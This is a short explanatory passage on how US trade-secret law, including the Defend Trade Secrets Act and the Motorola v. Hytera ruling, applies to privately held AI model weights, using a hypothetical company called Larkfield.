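Weights that a company keeps private can be trade secrets, whether or not they contain copies of anything. American law protects information that is valuable because other people don't know it, as long as its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The owner does not have to register it. Publishing the weights ends the protection, which is one reason Mistral has to rely on its licence.

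The US Defend Trade Secrets Act can apply to theft abroad if the thief is American or if something that furthered the theft happened in the United States. In 2024 a federal appeals court applied it to Hytera, a Chinese company that had used Motorola's stolen secrets to make two-way radios. Hytera had promoted the radios at American trade shows, so the court allowed Motorola to claim for sales in other countries. If someone stole Larkfield's weights and advertised a service based on them in the United States, an American court could likewise allow a claim for sales in other countries, even if Larkfield's parent was by then a foreign company.

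This protects the owner against thieves but gives a regulator no power over the owner. Larkfield could even cite its trade secrets as a reason not to let a court's experts examine the weights. American judges usually deal with that objection by limiting who can see the material and punishing anyone who leaks it. They would have more trouble punishing a leak if the experts had to examine the weights in Singapore.
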